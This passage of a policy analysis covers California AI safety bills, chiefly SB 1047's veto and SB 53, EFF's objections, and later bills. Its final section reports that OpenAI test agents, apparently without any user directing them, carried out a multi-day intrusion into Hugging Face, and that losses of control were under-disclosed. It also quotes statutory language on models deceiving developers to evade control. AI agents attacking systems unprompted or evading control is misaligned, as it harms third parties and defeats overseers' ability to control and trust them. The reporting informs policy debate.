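The March text's test of comparable performance would also have covered efficient models, but AEI, a free-market think tank, warned that the test would have a "cascading downward effect". Microsoft was already building small models that did very well on common tests, and as small models improved, more of them would match a regulated model and be regulated too. Removing the performance test made the bill's scope much clearer but left efficient models outside it.

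The complaint that the threshold was too broad is weaker than the complaint that it was too narrow. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have had to test it and take precautions, but the bill did not classify the model as dangerous, and a developer whose tests found no harm could go ahead. The developer of an efficient model below the threshold would have had no duties under the bill, even if the model was very dangerous.

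Regulators could have corrected some of this. The final bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by 2027 and every year after that, to reflect technical developments and cover models that posed a significant risk. After the bill passed, Mozilla complained that nothing required the state to update the thresholds "as AI proves safe". That overstated the problem, although the old thresholds would have stayed in force if the agency failed to act. The larger limitation was that the agency could not extend the bill to a dangerous new model that cost less than $100 million to train.

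### Whether the bill restricted speech

The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* made the First Amendment objection most directly. The trade group argued that code is protected speech and that the bill was a "prior restraint", a restriction that stops speech before it happens. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints.

It relied on *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, Supreme Court cases about indecent material online and the sale of violent video games to children. Neither decided whether computer code is speech. EFF's own case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, was a more relevant precedent. In the 1990s EFF represented Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed a government licence under export rules to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected expression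 and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

Salib and colleagues, three law professors who disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, argued that such cases do not carry over to model weights. Programmers write source code and read it to learn each other's ideas, but no one writes weights, and experts have struggled for months to interpret even a small part of what a model's weights do. The bill restricted the release of weights because of what a model could do, which the professors thought had nothing to do with any message. They also thought that a model's answers were usually not human expression, since its makers often don't anticipate or agree with them.

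They did not claim that AI falls outside the First Amendment. A law forbidding models to criticise the government would still be unconstitutional, and people use AI to compose their own speech. But they expected courts to allow a rule aimed at mass-casualty weapons if it served an important purpose and did not restrict much more expression than necessary.

This argument seems persuasive for weights. The comparison with Bernstein's licence was also weak, because SB 1047 did not require developers to get the state's permission before publishing. The June version came closer to a licence by requiring an auditor's certificate before release, but the final bill dropped that requirement.

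A speech challenge might have had more success against the duty to publish safety protocols and audit reports, since the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. A later suit by Elon Musk's company xAI offers some guidance. It challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) covers Judge Jesus Bernal's March 2026 decision not to block the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Bernal still saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI eventually winning, and that the company appealed.

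Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill unconstitutional, but on other grounds, saying it was too vague and excessively burdened trade between states. Its vagueness argument resembled EFF's complaint about undefined terms, though EFF presented that as a policy problem and did not suggest that a court should strike the bill down.

### Where the other groups stood

Several large developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposed the bill. Kohler reports that Anthropic instead gave it measured support after Wiener adopted some of the amendments it had suggested, and that the company said serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away.

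The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill partly because it thought exempting derivative models would entrench the largest companies. But those companies train original models and would have had to follow the rules. The exemption would have most helped people who adapt other developers' models, including the open-source users whom other critics wanted to protect.

Only Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, shared EFF's formal position. The open-source groups and Anthropic wanted to rewrite the bill's safety rules, while EFF proposed an amendment to make it a bill about the computing cluster.

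| Group | Position in 2024 | Main reason | Change sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Support if amended | Vague duties, and neglect of present harms | Focus the bill on CalCompute |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Not given in the June committee analysis | Not given there |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Critical of the bill as written | Harm to open-source developers | Clearer and more proportionate duties, and rules for updating thresholds |
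| Trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Liability for other people's misuse, and conflict with federal policy | Reject the bill in favour of a national approach |
| Anthropic | Measured support after amendments | Catastrophic misuse might be near | Amendments, some of which Wiener adopted |
| The bill's three sponsors | Support | Catastrophic risk, and concentrated control of computing power | None; they promoted the bill |

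## The veto and EFF's stance on later California bills

Newsom explained his veto in a message to the state senate, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full, with objections, in his newsletter, thezvi. Newsom mainly objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence, and pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing and to his own agencies' studies of AI threats to California's infrastructure.

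Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought the state might have to act without Congress.

### Newsom's reasons beside EFF's

Newsom's and EFF's positions were closest on the idea that a model's danger depends on how people use it. EFF had called models tools that people can use for good or bad purposes, and took its phishing example from an essay titled *AI safety is not a model property*. But Newsom's complaint suggested a need for rules on particular uses, which EFF had not asked for.

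Newsom and EFF also both emphasised harms that were already visible. Newsom said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. But he vetoed SB 892, the state-purchasing bill that EFF had discussed but not opposed in its summer round-up. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), he thought SB 892 would delay the modernisation of state computer systems.

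EFF's letter and Newsom's veto message had little else in common. Newsom discussed the size of models, which EFF had not raised, and did not address EFF's complaints about vague definitions and customer records. EFF had objected to harsh penalties, but Newsom called for "severe consequences for bad actors". EFF feared that only large companies could afford to enter the market, while Newsom celebrated California as the home of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His veto also ended CalCompute, the one part of the bill that EFF wanted, though he did not mention it.

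Supporters of SB 1047 doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons for the veto. Mowshowitz noted that Newsom had earlier warned about a chilling effect on small developers but now faulted the bill for leaving them out. He thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill.

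Mowshowitz also argued that rules on uses would be worse for small developers than SB 1047. Such rules apply to anyone who deploys a model in a restricted way, and he expected the restrictions to multiply. He thought they would also do little to prevent catastrophes, because nobody can enforce limits on a capable model once its weights are public. His point about small developers is a good one, and it bears on EFF's worry about competition, because a rule about uses doesn't protect startups unless lawmakers add a size threshold.

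### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The group published its final report in June 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the report favoured requiring developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. It also recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines pose.

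Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was moving through the legislature before the report came out. According to CalMatters, he told an Assembly committee on 16 July that for most of the year the bill had contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. That early version was close to the bill EFF had asked for in 2024. Wiener then added disclosure and reporting rules based on the working group's report.

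In September 2025, Senator Scott Wiener narrowed SB 53 to meet industry objections, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites observers who had expected the bill to do better than SB 1047 because it replaced "prescriptive engineering mandates" with disclosure.

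The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

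### What became of EFF's objections

| EFF's objection in 2024 | What SB 53 does | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague definitions | Lists the catastrophic risks it covers, with numerical thresholds | Largely |
| Criminal penalties for wrong predictions | Imposes civil penalties only, and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith | Yes |
| Responsibility for misuse by others | Makes developers follow their own published frameworks | Largely |
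| Customer records and shutdown | Places no duties on computing clusters and requires no shutdown capability | Yes |
| Burden on small firms | Reserves the main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Almost entirely |
| CalCompute needs full funding and independence | Creates a planning group, if the legislature pays for it | No |
| Attention drawn to distant catastrophes | Keeps catastrophic risk as its subject | No |

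SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill has no catch-all for harms "of comparable severity", so EFF's question about who would judge the comparison no longer arises. Some judgement is still needed, for example on whether a model "materially" contributed to the harm.

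SB 53 also doesn't tell developers how safe their models must be. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. It runs the test and reports the result honestly, but a user later makes a weapon with the model's help in a way the test missed. The developer has not broken SB 53, although the victims might still sue for negligence. If the developer had skipped the test, it could owe a penalty of up to $1 million even if nobody was hurt.

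This largely answers EFF's complaint that developers cannot control their users, because the penalty is for breaking the developer's own promise. Another law firm's briefing, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, also concludes that SB 53 imposes no downstream liability. But SB 53 is stricter than the final SB 1047 in one way, because SB 1047 allowed civil penalties for breaking its safety rules only after actual harm or an imminent threat.

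EFF had thought 30 days was too short for developers to find and correct honest errors. SB 53 has no correction period, though the California Chamber of Commerce asked for one of 60 days. The omission matters less than it would have in 2024, because a mistaken safety forecast is not a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. This exception does not cover late reports or missing documents.

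A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue limit has much less to do. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. EFF's fear that only the richest companies could cope with the rules hardly applies to this law.

The revenue limit is hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto message. He had objected to using a model's size as a measure of danger, then signed a law that uses both the model's size and the company's. His working group's report had advised against thresholds based on the developer because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. One could defend the limit because a disclosure law does less damage when it covers the wrong companies, and because the Department of Technology must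 recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Even so, Newsom's signature supports those who doubted that size was his decisive objection to SB 1047.

CalCompute made little progress towards what EFF wanted. At the July hearing, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that more than 200 researchers were already using Empire AI, a similar public project in New York. SB 53 only revives the planning consortium from the final SB 1047, with a report due by January 2027. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that even the consortium again depends on the legislature providing money, and that the rule on private donations is unchanged.

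### EFF's position on SB 53 and other bills

The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists more than 50 supporters, five opponents and four groups that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it, but EFF is not among them. Nobody spoke for EFF at the July hearing either. Oakland Privacy, which had shared EFF's formal position on SB 1047, registered full support for SB 53.

EFF may have had a view on SB 53 that neither record shows. In April 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee left EFF off its list of opponents of another AI bill, SB 813. Yet EFF's lobbyist Becca Cramer Mowder testified on SB 813 at that month's hearing, and CalMatters' *Electronic Frontier Foundation* lists EFF as opposed to it. The Assembly committee also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53 after the September amendments. EFF had fewer reasons to object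 than in 2024, but that is not evidence that it supported the law.

SB 813 took a very different approach to AI safety. In its original form, the Attorney General would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence against any claim except intentional misconduct. Committee staff imagined a company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system but put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held the company or the developer liable.

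After these criticisms, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could try to rebut. A later version of *SB 813* proposed a state commission to designate the certifying bodies. In August 2026 the software trade association BSA was still warning that the bill could move California away from international standards. EFF testified on the original proposal, so its testimony doesn't establish its view of the later version.

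CalMatters lists EFF as an opponent of SB 813 but does not give its reasons. Among the other opponents, the Chamber of Commerce complained of unclear criteria, and the Consumer Attorneys of California objected to taking away injured people's rights. EFF could have shared either concern. Its opposition shows that it would not back every proposal to reduce developers' liability.

EFF also opposed SB 243, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots. As the Senate committee described it that April, the bill required operators to remind users that a chatbot is not human and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The bill addressed present harms of the kind EFF had accused SB 1047 of overshadowing, but that was evidently not enough to win EFF's support. CalMatters gives no reasons for the opposition here either, and EFF may have accepted that the harms were serious but thought the bill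 was a bad remedy.

EFF has continued to raise concerns about small developers. In a letter of 1 June 2026, EFF (2026) opposed AB 412, which would require developers to keep a list of the copyrighted works used to train their models. It argued that the cost would "entrench the larger players", much as it had said of SB 1047. This time it also explicitly defended open-source experimentation and independent developers who adapt existing models. The argument is stronger against AB 412 because SB 1047 would have applied to very few of those who make generative models available to Californians, while AB 412, according to EFF, would apply to all of them except universities and governments.

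### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

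Bonta brought the case under older, more general laws. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which could violate SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

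The remedies may help to explain the choice. The Unfair Competition Law limits penalties to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 provides mainly for civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

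SB 53's reporting rule may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill would count a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it damaged property. The September amendments limited this to cases of death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any from the attack. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about both conditions. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, of which it had publicly disclosed 27.

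The attack is also relevant to two arguments EFF made in 2024. EFF had said that developers cannot control what other people do with their models, but these agents were OpenAI's own and no outside user directed them. EFF had also criticised the March bill for not defining "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". An unrequested cyberattack lasting two and a half days would easily have counted as one, while SB 53's more precise definition may not cover it.
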